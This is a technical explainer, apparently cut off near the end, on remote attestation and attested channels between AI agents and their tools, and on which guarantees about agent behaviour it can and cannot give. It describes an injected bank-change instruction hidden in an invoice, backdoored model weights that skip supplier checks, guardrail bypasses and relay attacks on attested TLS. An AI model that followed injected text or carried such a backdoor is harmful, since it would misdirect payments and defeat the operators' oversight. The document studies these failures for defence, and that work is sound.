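# Attested communication channels between AI agents and their tools: what remote attestation can and cannot guarantee about agent behaviour

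## How remote attestation works and where it enters an agent system

In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and the software it is running. A bank's server might require this evidence before transacting with another machine, or a hospital's before sending out patient records. Both examples come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document that sets out a common vocabulary for the field.

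Several research groups and companies want to use remote attestation for AI agents, in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. They propose *attested channels*, which are encrypted connections tied to attestation evidence about one or both ends. An agent's software can then check which program is running at the other end before it sends data or accepts an instruction. A successful check identifies that program. Whether it also supports conclusions about what an agent will do, or what the people running it intend, depends on what the evidence covers and who controls the parts it leaves out.

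### Parties and connections

*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a support ticket. The user wants the ticket changed. The *agent operator* is the person or organisation that configures and instructs the agent and gives it credentials. A model provider runs the language model, a tool provider runs the ticketing service, and an *infrastructure provider*, usually a cloud company, owns or administers the underlying machines. The agent may also hand part of the job to peer agents controlled by other operators. One company often fills several of these roles, but each role carries different powers. For instance, an administrator at the cloud company can normally read the machines' memory, even though nobody meant to show that administrator the ticket.

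The *orchestration code* connects these parties. It is the program around the language model that passes it inputs and carries out its tool calls and delegations. The model only produces text, so when it outputs a request to close ticket T-17, the orchestration code sends that request. The orchestration code has connections to the model, to tools and to other agents.

The connection to the model carries the most data, because at each step the orchestration code sends the accumulated context (instructions, conversation, retrieved documents, earlier tool results) and gets back the next step. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, points out that a cloud provider that controls the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can read that context and the model's weights unencrypted, whatever protection the application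 adds.

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A *tool server* offers a list of functions, and the agent's side calls one by name with arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) allows the server to be a local process or a remote service. A local server shares the trust boundary of the agent's own machine, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), while a remote one is exposed like any other network service. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026), a study of attacks through MCP servers, explains that the agent's side sees only the server's structured response, not its memory or the logic that produced the response.

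MCP's main development kits had close to half a billion monthly downloads when the project released the current version on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That version removed sessions, so each request is independent and can reach any copy of the server behind a load balancer. Two calls a second apart may reach different machines, and the agent operator cannot use evidence about one machine to verify the other.

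The corresponding standard for communication between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes the standard's central feature, the *agent card*, which is a structured description an agent publishes of what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and delegate tasks based on it.

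### What TLS leaves open

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind https, encrypts these connections when they cross the internet. In the opening handshake, the server presents a certificate, signed by a certificate authority, that links a public key to a hostname. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key. The client now knows that it has reached the holder of the key for the ticketing company's domain, but not which program holds that key. An intruder who has taken over the ticketing server can keep presenting its valid certificate (Mihalcea, 2026, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols*, IETF draft), and the handshake will still succeed.

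A valid certificate doesn't make a server suitable, because an attacker can hold one for their own domain (Metere, 2026, *Attested Tool-Server Admission*).

Other common mechanisms verify different things. OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account, establishes whether a client may use a service. Ding and colleagues note that the access token stays valid even if the tool provider later rolls the server back to a vulnerable version or routes the call through an undeclared proxy. Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, added signatures on agent cards. According to *card signing*, a documentation page for the agent framework AG2, such a signature remains valid after the card has been cached or passed through a registry, where TLS no longer protects it. However, a valid signature does not show that the card's description is accurate.

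Attestation would add evidence about the software. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* working group is chartered to standardize a way to carry that evidence over TLS 1.3 connections while keeping the usual check of the server's identity.

### Attestation, one step at a time

In RFC 9334, the *attester* is the machine that must provide evidence about itself. A *verifier* checks that evidence, and a *relying party* acts on the verifier's result. If the agent operator wants to know what the ticketing server is running before sending it any tickets, the server is the attester, the orchestration code is the relying party, and the verifier is a service or piece of software that the operator trusts. The tool provider can also demand evidence from the agent's machine before accepting a call.

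**Measured boot.** Attestation starts when the attester boots, before anyone connects. Each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, recording a cryptographic hash that changes if the software changes. In RFC 9334's example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. The kernel could then measure an application. This order makes the record credible because a malicious kernel's hash is recorded before the kernel runs.

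The file has to be somewhere the kernel cannot rewrite. On many machines that place is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with registers that software can extend but not simply overwrite. Extending a register means computing

new value = hash(old value ‖ measurement)

where ‖ joins the two strings end to end. The final value therefore depends on the exact sequence of components loaded, as Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains. Malicious software can add to the sequence but cannot work its way back to the value that an honest boot would have produced. Nothing measures the first layer. The verifier has to accept it on the manufacturer's word, which is why engineers call it a root of trust.

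When somebody requests evidence, the verifier sends a *nonce*, an unpredictable number used only once, which the attester must include in what it signs. This prevents an intruder from replaying evidence from before the server was compromised. The nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that the measured values may be much older. For example, a server that booted in March and was compromised in May by an attack on its running memory can answer a June nonce with its March measurements. Signed timestamps are an alternative, but in many protected environments the only clock is outside, where the host controls it.

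**Signed evidence.** The attester's hardware signs a statement containing the measurements and the nonce. This statement is the *evidence*, which engineers also call a quote. The formats also have room for a short value that the software chooses, often the hash of a public key, which is one of several ways to tie the evidence to a particular connection.

The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to a root key that belongs to the manufacturer, such as AMD or Intel. RFC 9334 calls the manufacturer's statement an *endorsement*. This check establishes only that genuine hardware of a known type made the signature.

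Next, the verifier compares the measurements with *reference values*, the measurements that approved software should produce. A policy can require an exact match or allow any of several approved builds.

A match means that the attester loaded the same bytes that somebody approved earlier. It doesn't show whether those bytes are any good, so it matters a lot where the reference values come from. The AI company Cohere offers a service that runs its models inside protected hardware. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the code is open and builds reproducibly, so an outsider can rebuild it and confirm that the published measurements correspond to the public source. If a tool provider keeps its source closed, the agent operator may learn only that the program is still the one the provider named.

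The verifier issues a signed result, and the relying party applies its own policy to that result to decide whether to release a secret or accept a connection or command. Mihalcea describes a workload that starts without credentials and receives its API keys and database passwords only after it passes attestation, so a server with the wrong software may run but can't get into the database. When the decision is about a connection or command, the orchestration code sends the ticket only if the result satisfies its policy.

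Sokolov tried most of these steps in a small experiment on a software-emulated TPM, using one register to represent the agent's model. The checking program accepted a fresh quote with the right measurements and rejected the quote after Sokolov changed the model's register. It also rejected an old quote checked against a new nonce, and a forged record of the agent's output attached to a valid quote. As Sokolov acknowledges, an emulated chip offers no hardware guarantee, so the experiment confirms that the procedure's logic works but does not test the strength of a real device.

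RFC 9334 describes two ways for evidence to reach a verifier. In the *background-check model*, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result. In the *passport model*, the attester goes to the verifier first, gets a signed result and shows it to any relying party that asks. Mihalcea considers the background-check model essential where freshness matters most, and the passport model better for scale or when the relying party cannot reach the verifier.

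Cohere uses both. For deployments on AMD processors, a program on the customer's side sends a new nonce and checks the processor's evidence itself. For those on Intel processors, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes. During those minutes, the customer relies on that earlier check and trusts Intel to have done it properly.

### What the hardware protects

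A TPM records what a machine loaded but does not stop the machine's administrators from reading or altering its memory. Proposals for agents therefore tend to use a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read or alter.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP draw this boundary around a whole virtual machine, called a *confidential VM*. The processor encrypts the VM's memory and shuts out the hypervisor, so the infrastructure provider's staff can't see inside as they normally could. Forough and colleagues consider both well suited to full agent services because existing software can run in them nearly unchanged. However, everyone has to trust all the code inside the VM, including its operating system. This is more code than with Intel's SGX, which protects only selected parts of an application. The two products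 do much the same job for an agent, but their evidence differs in format. SEV-SNP reports a measurement of the VM at launch, while TDX reports one register for the initial image and four more that software can extend later.

Neither covers the graphics processor (GPU), which holds the model's weights and its working memory of the conversation during computation. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that protects the GPU's memory and the computation there. A *confidential GPU* like this produces separate evidence, which traces back to NVIDIA's keys. In Cohere's service, this evidence covers the GPU's firmware and driver, and shows that confidential mode is on and debugging is off. A customer who wants to keep prompts from the infrastructure provider needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU, and Cohere's software checks both before it sends anything.

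Agent designs place the boundary differently. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) puts several mutually distrustful agents inside one confidential VM and links it to a confidential GPU. *Grimlock* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design from the games company Roblox, gives each agent its own confidential VM and forces all its traffic through a guard program in another. In both designs, much that an agent depends on lies outside the boundary. Forough and colleagues place external storage, search backends and tools outside it, or only partly within. The ticketing server remains unverified unless it produces evidence too. Laboratory work has shown that an attacker with physical access to the machines is also a real threat.

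### Two things called "attestation"

Papers on agents use "attestation" in two different senses. Wu and colleagues use it to mean hardware evidence. The guard at the far end supplies signed evidence from its TEE, and none of the agent's data passes until a verifier has appraised that evidence.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes a "capability attestation" for MCP, in which an authority issues each tool server a *capability certificate*. In the paper's version, the authority is a platform vendor such as Anthropic or JetBrains. The certificate gives the server's name, the kinds of function it may offer, the issuer and an expiry date. To get one, a commercial provider proves control of its internet domain, and an open-source maintainer proves their identity and control of an account on a package registry. Unlike remote attestation, this process doesn't measure the server's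 program. Metere's design doesn't either. The tool server publishes a small signed file with its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle, and the agent's side checks the signature against a list of keys fixed in advance. The file also includes a version number, but this is only the signer's claim.

If somebody replaces the program on the ticketing server but leaves its keys and files in place, the certificate still verifies until it expires or the authority revokes it. Fresh hardware evidence will contain a different measurement, provided the machine measures that program. But a measurement can't establish whether anyone has authorised the server to receive confidential records, which is the purpose of the certificate. Ding and colleagues' design requires both authorisation and a software check. It issues a short-lived permit for one bounded operation, valid only on a server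 that has recently passed the check.

Other sources use "attestation" even more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to assurances about an AI model's performance, fairness or robustness. Sokolov uses "software attestation" for a log of actions that an agent's own runtime signs. The signature shows that the log was signed with a key the runtime holds, but the runtime could still produce a valid signature if someone had swapped the model or switched off a safety filter.

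## What follows logically from a valid attestation, and what does not

A relying party wants to know how the other side will behave, and attestation gives it a signature over some hashes. Getting from one to the other takes a chain of inferences:

1. The signature verifies, so genuine hardware signed the evidence.
2. Genuine hardware signed it, so the machine loaded software with this hash.
3. The hash matches a reference value, so the software is the code that somebody reviewed.
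4. Somebody reviewed the code, so it has a certain property, such as refusing to pay the same invoice twice.
5. The code has that property, so the agent will act in a certain way.

Every step needs a further assumption, and the assumptions get harder to defend on the way down.

### What each step assumes

A valid signature shows only that someone used the certified key. To conclude that genuine hardware made the signature, the verifier has to assume that nobody has extracted the key. Designers often leave key extraction out of their threat model. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), a design for testing agents under regulators' supervision, and *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* both exclude attacks that need physical access to the machine.

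Measurements describe software as it was when loaded, so a verifier must separately assume that it is still running unaltered. Sadeghi and Stüble stated this assumption explicitly two decades ago in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, and thought it hard to satisfy because an attacker could exploit a bug in the operating system after startup. Running software in a TEE doesn't remove this problem, because a TEE doesn't fix bugs in the software inside it.

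Somebody has to connect the hash to reviewed code, for example through a reproducible build like Cohere's. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) counts the relying party's own verifier among the code that must be correct, since a verifier with the wrong reference value will accept the wrong program. In *RA-WEBs* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2024), the verifier computes the reference value from the source code itself. The company running the service must then be willing to hand over its source code, which Akama and colleagues concede is a common drawback in remote attestation.

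Updates make this step harder. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) points out that if customers can install any subset of a program's patches, the number of legitimate binaries grows exponentially with the number of patches. Ten independent patches allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, each with its own hash, and somebody must have approved the combination in use.

Inferring a property from the fact that code was reviewed assumes that the reviewers were competent and looked for that property. This can be a modest assumption for a small conventional program, because a reviewer can read the few lines that check invoice numbers, test them and perhaps prove them correct. But the attestation evidence does not record any of this work. As Haldar and colleagues put it, the relying party trusts the program to behave because the vendor claims that it will.

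A conventional program's behaviour follows almost directly from its code. If the code refuses duplicate invoice numbers, the program will refuse this one. But an agent's orchestration code sends what the model requests, and that request depends on weights that no reviewer can read like source code and on text that arrives later. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that even the same weights and the same input can produce different outputs. The hash of the weights establishes only which model is running. Anything further about the agent's conduct has to come from testing that model, and tests cover only some of the situations it will meet.

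### An invoice that passes every check

Suppose a company's agent reads a $4,800 invoice from a paper supplier and calls a payment tool. The agent's orchestration code runs in a confidential VM and its model on a confidential GPU. A payments company runs the tool in a separate confidential VM. The agent's evidence covers the orchestration code, the weights and the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model first). The tool's evidence covers the payment program. Each side checks the other's fresh evidence over an attested channel and finds that it matches the expected values.

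The agent operator knows that the request goes to the program that the payments company published, and that no cloud administrator can read the account number or change the amount in transit. The payments company knows that the request came from the approved orchestration code and model, not from a script with stolen credentials. If an auditor has reviewed the tool's source, the agent operator can also rely on the auditor's findings, for example that the tool debits exactly the amount requested. These conclusions rule out an impostor server, a modified runtime and a snooping host, any of which could cause financial loss.

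A valid attestation does not establish whether the company owes $4,800, whether the account belongs to the supplier, or why the agent operator wants to pay. The payment can go wrong in at least five ways even when every check passes.

Suppose first that a fraudster intercepts the invoice and adds a line in white text saying that the supplier has moved to a new bank. The model puts the new account number into its request. The invoice is data that arrived after loading, so the measured components are unchanged. Otsuka and colleagues describe the same situation, in which the token is correctly signed and the model's hash matches, but the agent carries out an attacker's instructions. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call this a hijacked authorized agent.

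Attestation evidence can also cover an agent's inputs. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the hardware signs a hash of the user's input together with the agent's response. A similar signature over the invoice and the payment request could let an investigator prove which document the agent had read, but only after the money was gone.

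The agent operator may also be at fault. For example, the finance manager who configures the agent might tell it to pay an invoice from the manager's own shell company for paper that never arrived. If the instruction comes as an ordinary message while the agent is running, the measurements don't cover it. If it is in the system prompt, the prompt's hash changes, but the payments company learns little from that. Developers treat system prompts as proprietary, as Jin and colleagues point out, so the reference value would probably come from the agent operator, and the payments company would be comparing two hashes of a text it cannot read.

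Poisoned weights also defeat the checks. Someone could tamper with the model's training so that it skips the supplier check whenever an invoice contains a certain phrase, and the developer could then publish the hash of the poisoned weights as the reference value. Attestation would guarantee only that those weights, including the backdoor, are unchanged. Forough and colleagues point out that such a model attests correctly and then produces the manipulated outputs. The defences they list, such as reproducible builds and records of how developers fine-tuned the model, have to work outside the TEE's own measurements.

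The payment tool could also be malicious. Its publisher might have written it to pay invoices, return receipts and occasionally add a request to confirm the details of the company's other accounts. It would still pass attestation because it is the program that its publisher named. A review of the source would probably catch this, but not a well-written tool that passes on false information from somebody else's database. Forough and colleagues make the general point that an attested identity does not guarantee truthfulness.

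Finally, the state around the program can change. The payment tool keeps a list of paid invoices on disk. After it pays the supplier, the infrastructure provider restores a snapshot from the day before, and the agent, which never got a receipt, tries again. The tool's hash is right and its evidence is fresh, but the restored list doesn't include the payment, so the tool pays twice. Forough and colleagues warn that many TEE deployments establish the identity of code better than the continuity of its state.

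More engineering can largely fix this last problem. The tool could store each version of its list with a number from a counter that only goes up, keep that counter where the infrastructure provider cannot reset it, and refuse any list with an old number.

### How agents differ from ordinary services

Forough and colleagues argue that four properties set agents apart from ordinary services, in response to the objection that a payment service can also have bugs, stale data or a crooked owner.

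The most important is that data can redirect what an agent does. In a conventional service, the developers' code determines what happens next, and that code is separate from the data it processes. In an agent, the model chooses which tool to call based on whatever is in its context, including the white text in the invoice. Forough and colleagues say that this has no meaningful analogue in conventional services. That is slightly overstated, because SQL injection, in which a database executes text from a web form as a command, is closely similar. But programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data separately, and language models have no equally reliable separation.

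An agent's authorization is also implicit. A conventional service checks a typed request against a credential with a defined scope, but an agent's limits are often only sentences in the system prompt and the user's instructions, such as "pay invoices for goods we have received". An attacker doesn't have to get past an authentication check if a sentence in a document can change how the model interprets those limits.

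The argument about state is weaker. Forough and colleagues contrast agents, which accumulate conversations, retrieved documents and fine-tuned adapters over long periods, with largely stateless services, but many conventional systems also hold years of customer data. The important difference is that an agent's sensitive state often isn't a set of separate records that could be given permissions. Forough and colleagues cite LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that could let one customer reconstruct another's conversation from data left in shared GPU memory.

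When one agent delegates a task to another, the user's original limits are passed along as text that every agent in the chain can misread or alter. Attesting the code at each step does not show that the limits reached the last agent unchanged.

Forough and colleagues also sort adversaries into four classes, in increasing order of strength, and set out what confidential computing (the use of TEEs to protect data during processing) can do about each:

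| Adversary | What it can do | What TEEs and attestation offer | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| External attacker | Plant instructions in documents or tool replies | Keep data inside the boundary from the infrastructure provider | Resistance to malicious content; unsafe plans that the agent carries out |
| Compromised co-tenant (another customer's workload on the same hardware) | Observe timing, caches and leftover GPU data | Partial protection against direct reading of memory | Strong protection against indirect leaks |
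| Malicious infrastructure provider | Control the hypervisor, scheduling and storage snapshots | Confidential prompts, weights and memory; integrity of measured code | Availability; rollback, without extra mechanisms; truthfulness of outside services |
| Compromised agent | Forge or replay messages; put false context into shared memory | Attested identity and authenticated channels | Honesty of an authenticated peer |

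Confidential computing is designed mainly to protect against the infrastructure provider, and its guarantees are strongest against that adversary. Forough and colleagues' table does not list the agent operator as an adversary. The closest category for a dishonest operator is the compromised agent, which also includes agents that were malicious from the start. Elsewhere, they explain that a TEE will run a misaligned or badly specified agent exactly as loaded. Their threat model also assumes that the measured code is the code the relying party intends to trust, and therefore that the hash corresponds to reviewed code.

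### Attesting properties instead of hashes

The relying party cares about behaviour, and in 2004 Haldar and colleagues proposed attesting it directly, an approach they called *semantic remote attestation*. It would use a trusted virtual machine of the kind that runs Java programs (not a confidential VM). The virtual machine could examine a program's code before running it, or monitor the program as it ran, and then report to a remote party that a given property held. Any program with that property would pass, whatever its hash.

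They built a prototype by modifying Java's networking code and tried it on a protocol similar to Gnutella, a file-sharing network whose members could easily lie to each other. The remote server sent the client's machine a small program, called a protocol watcher, to inspect every outgoing message. The watcher checked that a client announcing itself gave its own network address, and that any file the client offered was really on its disk. A run of 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the watcher.

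In a second application, volunteers' computers searched for large prime numbers. The server used the virtual machine to test each computer's speed and arithmetic precision before assigning work.

The approach had two difficulties that remain relevant. First, the virtual machine and its standard libraries still needed ordinary hash attestation, because an attacker could swap in a weaker security component. Second, useful properties were scarce, because most methods of program analysis protected a computer from the code it ran, and few checked properties that mattered to a remote server. For example, monitoring could establish that a file existed, but a client could still offer a file with a misleading name.

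Sadeghi and Stüble started from a different worry. If services accepted only certain hashes, large vendors could shut out Linux or OpenOffice, and every security patch could lock users out of data tied to the old configuration. In their *property-based attestation*, a trusted third party examines a configuration S and signs a certificate that S provides property P. The relying party accepts the claim if

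- the machine's security chip has signed its configuration S and a fresh nonce;
- the third party has signed a certificate for the pair (S′, P′); and
- S = S′ and P′ is the property that the relying party asked for.

They outlined cryptographic proofs that could establish all of this without revealing S, so the relying party would learn that the machine had the property but not which operating system it used.

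In property-based attestation, determining which properties a configuration provides was harder than the cryptography. Sadeghi and Stüble considered this difficult, perhaps impossible, in practice, and wrote that even the companies demanding properties could not specify them formally. The scheme therefore needs a third party that both sides trust completely. That party must also withdraw a certificate when someone finds a bug that undermines the certified property. Short expiry dates are one way to handle this, which Sadeghi and Stüble called simple but unsatisfying. In effect, a specialist reviews the configuration, and the relying party depends on that specialist's judgment.

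*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) revives the idea for large language models. It defines a property as a relationship between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For example, a property might be that fine-tuning model A on dataset D produced model B, or that model B got a certain score on a benchmark. The operation runs inside a confidential VM with a confidential GPU, which measures the inputs and outputs and signs the result.

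Training datasets are often too large for protected memory, so the program reads records in random order from a disk that the host could tamper with. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore use a *multiset hash*. The program updates this hash with each record it reads, and the result is the same whatever order the records arrive in.

This extends the evidence further back than a hash of the finished weights. For the poisoned invoice model, a buyer could learn which starting model and data went into the fine-tuning. If the poison was in that data, the evidence would include the poisoned dataset's hash, but someone would still have to find the problem. The verifier also still needs reference values from a trusted authority. A benchmark score accurately reports a past test, but using it to judge how the agent will handle the next invoice is still a prediction.

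### The case for measuring more, and for a small gate

Nobody can attest what a model will do, so the best response to these limits is to measure more of the system and see how much that rules out. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* combines measurements of the agent program, the model, any fine-tuned adapters and the prompts into a single attested identity. Substituting a cheaper model or editing the prompt would change that identity, so nobody could do either unnoticed. The system also keeps a tamper-evident log that links each output to the agent's identity, input, context and policy.

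Attestation is more useful after something has gone wrong than before. If the agent pays a fraudster, the log shows which invoice, prompt and weights led to the payment, and the agent operator cannot plausibly blame a different version. Attestation is less useful beforehand because the design assumes that a component will behave according to its measurement once it has passed validation, and that assumption is in doubt for a language model.

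We can infer more about conduct from an attestation when the system includes a *policy gate*, which is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses each action under written rules. For the invoice agent, the rules might permit payments only to accounts in the supplier register, only up to $10,000, and only once per invoice number. A reviewer can read a gate like this in an afternoon. If the reviewer is right that the gate enforces these rules, they hold whatever the model outputs, so a valid signature can support the conclusion that this system will not pay an unregistered account. This is Haldar and colleagues' earlier idea of monitoring a program as it runs, applied to the model.

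The gate blocks payment to the fraudster's new account because the account number is not in the register, and it would also block a poisoned model's request to pay that account. It can stop the double payment if its own record of paid invoices survives the rollback. It cannot stop a dishonest payment tool, which receives the money after the gate has approved the request.

The guarantee depends on several conditions. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), a design for gates between agents and tools, requires that no path lead around the gate. Removing a tool from the agent's list is not enough if the agent can still call it. The gate must also check every field that matters, because checking only the tool's name would let any account number through. The caller's identity must come from a source that the agent doesn't control, or the agent could choose which policy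 applies to it.

Under these conditions, the same call with the same rules and trusted state always gets the same decision. But the gate cannot recover hidden meaning from free text. A payment to a registered supplier could carry confidential information in its reference field, and a gate that checks only accounts and amounts would approve it.

Duddu and colleagues' system generates new rules for each task. A planning model turns the user's request into an ordered list of expected tool calls, and the system signs a manifest containing that list, the permitted system calls, the applicable regulations and the conditions for stopping. A measured monitor compares each action with the manifest and blocks anything that doesn't match. This is stricter than a standing policy, because an agent asked to pay one invoice has permission to do little else.

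It also brings language models back into the gate. One model produces the plan, and another judges whether an action complies with the data-protection and health-privacy laws that the prototype covers. We can conclude no more from the judging model's hash than from the hash of a model that acts. Duddu and colleagues also use a narrow threat model. They assume that the attacker can manipulate only the outside sources that the agent reads, and that the models come from trusted public sources and so don't have poisoned weights.

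Jin and colleagues' experiment shows that a check can provably run and still often fail. They measure open-source guardrails, programs that screen an agent's inputs and outputs, while the developer's agent stays private and unmeasured. Their verification caught every simulated attack: 10 changes to the guardrail's code, 100 altered attestation documents and 100 altered responses. But one of the guardrails, the language model Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. A user could therefore have valid proof that the guardrail ran on a harmful response, even though it failed to recognise the harm.

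A private agent also creates a technical risk, because a flaw in the measured program could let the agent run commands inside the protected area and bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts, and nothing executable, from the developer.

### How far this closes the gap to the operator's intent

The finance manager's shell company is a harder case for the gate than the fraudster's white text. If the shell company is in the supplier register and the invoice is for $4,800, the payment satisfies every rule. Under Duddu and colleagues' scheme, the manifest would come from the manager's own request, so it would list the fraudulent payment as the expected action, and the monitor would prevent the agent from doing anything else. Neither of the laws the prototype covers is about fake invoices.

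Otsuka and colleagues first leave open whether cryptography could ever prove intent and later conclude that it cannot. An example supports their conclusion. Suppose two companies have the same agent, the same prompt and the same request to pay the same paper supplier $4,800. One company received the paper it is paying for, while a manager at the other is using the payment to steal. The evidence is identical except for nonces and keys, so no verifier can use it alone to tell which company is which. More measurements would help only if they covered something that differs between the two, such as a warehouse's delivery record, and someone would then have to trust the warehouse.

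A gate can still make intent matter less, depending on who writes the rules and whether they are published. If the agent operator writes them and keeps them secret, the payments company sees only the hash of an unknown policy and learns almost nothing. If the operator publishes them, the payments company knows the limits of what this agent can do through this connection, whatever anyone tells it to do. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* goes further by dividing authority between two policies. The owner's policy sets the maximum that an agent may do, and the agent's own policy can only remove permissions. A payments company in the owner's position could be sure that no agent's payment exceeds $10,000 without asking what its customers want.

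Otsuka and colleagues observe that an agent can satisfy every constraint on its visible behaviour while pursuing a harmful objective. The manager could stay within the limits by splitting a large theft into payments of $9,000, and a rule on monthly totals would only slow the theft. The rules can't block everything a thief might do, because a payment agent must be able to pay suppliers. The evidence also doesn't cover payments made outside the gate. If the gate refuses a transfer, the manager can still make it by hand, unless the bank accepts only attested requests.

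Accountants already guard against this kind of fraud by not letting the person who approves payments add suppliers to the register. A gate could enforce this separation by requiring signatures from two different keys for every new supplier, and attestation could show the payments company that the gate contains this requirement. But attestation could not show that two different people hold the keys, or that those people aren't working together.

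## Formal analysis of how evidence is tied to a connection

Anyone who receives a signed set of measurements can copy and forward it. An agent's orchestration code can therefore get genuine evidence about an approved ticketing server over a connection that ends at a different machine. The signature verifies and the measurement matches, but the ticket goes to whoever controls the other machine. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (Knauth, Steiner and colleagues, 2018), which presents a design for attested TLS, describes this problem as a compromised endpoint that can claim properties belonging to a third system.

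The usual remedy is *channel binding*, including in the evidence a value unique to one encrypted connection. Designers typically add the evidence early in the connection, according to *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023). Formal analysis has since shown that several of the values designers chose don't solve the problem.

### Replay, diversion and relay

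In a *replay* attack, somebody presents old evidence, which a fresh nonce prevents.

In a *diversion* attack, an attacker redirects a connection meant for one server to a different machine that can supply accurate, acceptable evidence about itself. Suppose a client checks only that it has reached genuine hardware running the ticketing company's published program. Any cloud customer could pass this check by running that program in a confidential VM, with their own settings and administrator account. The client also needs to check whose server it is, using the ordinary TLS certificate.

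In a *relay* attack, the evidence is fresh and comes from the right server, but someone else receives the data. Let A be the agent's orchestration code, T the tool server, and M an attacker who can redirect A's traffic:

1. A → M: connection request and a fresh nonce
2. M → T: a separate connection request and the same nonce
3. T → M: signed evidence covering T's measurements and the nonce
4. M → A: the same evidence
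5. A → M: the ticket

M can then forward the ticket to T and return T's real answer. The agent sees that its ticket is closed and has no reason to suspect anything. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this outcome an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*.

M must also pass as T in the TLS handshake. This is trivial if A accepts a self-signed certificate and relies on attestation alone. If A requires a certificate from a recognised authority, M needs the matching private key. Protecting against an intruder who holds such a key is one of the main reasons to add attestation to TLS, so a good binding should keep working after the key leaks.

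### Before, during or after the handshake

A TLS 1.3 handshake uses a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The client picks a secret number x and sends gˣ in its opening message, ClientHello. The server picks its own secret number y and sends gʸ in its reply, ServerHello. Both can then compute the shared secret gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper who sees only gˣ and gʸ cannot. The server then sends its certificate and signs the messages so far with the certificate's private key, so the client can verify who chose y. Finally, each side sends a Finished message confirming that both saw the same handshake.

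*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) classifies attested TLS by when the attester signs its claims.

**Pre-handshake attestation** produces the evidence before the client connects. Knauth and colleagues put the evidence in the server's certificate, which keeps changes to the TLS library small. But a client that has not yet connected cannot contribute a nonce.

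**Intra-handshake attestation** produces the evidence during the handshake. The evidence can include a nonce from the connecting client, and the client knows the result as soon as the handshake ends. But this approach requires changes to TLS software, and Sardar (2026) criticizes it as invasive.

**Post-handshake attestation** starts once the encrypted connection exists. Both ends then share secrets they can use to bind the evidence to it, and they can repeat the check on a connection that stays open for hours. However, the connection is usable before the evidence arrives, so the orchestration code has to hold back the ticket until the check is complete.

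In July 2026 Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, summarised the attacks they knew of for each timing:

| Timing | Attacks listed | Main practical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-handshake | Replay, diversion | Evidence may be old |
| Intra-handshake | Diversion, relay | Changes to TLS software |
| Post-handshake | None | Application must wait for the check |

No one has yet proved post-handshake attestation secure. In March 2026 Sardar was still analysing the leading design, which uses *exported authenticators*, proofs of identity that one end can send over an open TLS connection. According to the IETF's record of that month's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, Jonathan Hoyland said he had analysed these authenticators formally and found that they don't bind to each other. If a machine attests at nine o'clock and the client receives a second attestation at ten,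 the protocol does not guarantee that both came from the same device. Sardar replied that runtime measurements from a TPM should provide that guarantee, but the ProVerif model at that point treated those measurements as constants.

### How an exporter binds evidence to one connection

TLS has a function called an *exporter*, which derives new values from the secrets of a connection. Sardar (2025), in *Insights from Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, identifies it as the basis of post-handshake attestation. Both ends compute

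cb = Exporter(TLS, label, context)

and the attester's hardware then signs

evidence = Sign(measurements, H(cb)).

"TLS" here stands for a secret that both ends derive from gˣʸ and a hash of every handshake message up to the server's Finished. The label is a fixed name that keeps this use of the exporter separate from others. The context contains a fresh nonce from the client, so the client can request new evidence later on the same connection and tell it apart from the old. H is a hash function that shrinks cb to fit the short field that the hardware lets software fill in. The client computes H(cb) itself and accepts the evidence only if that field contains the same value.

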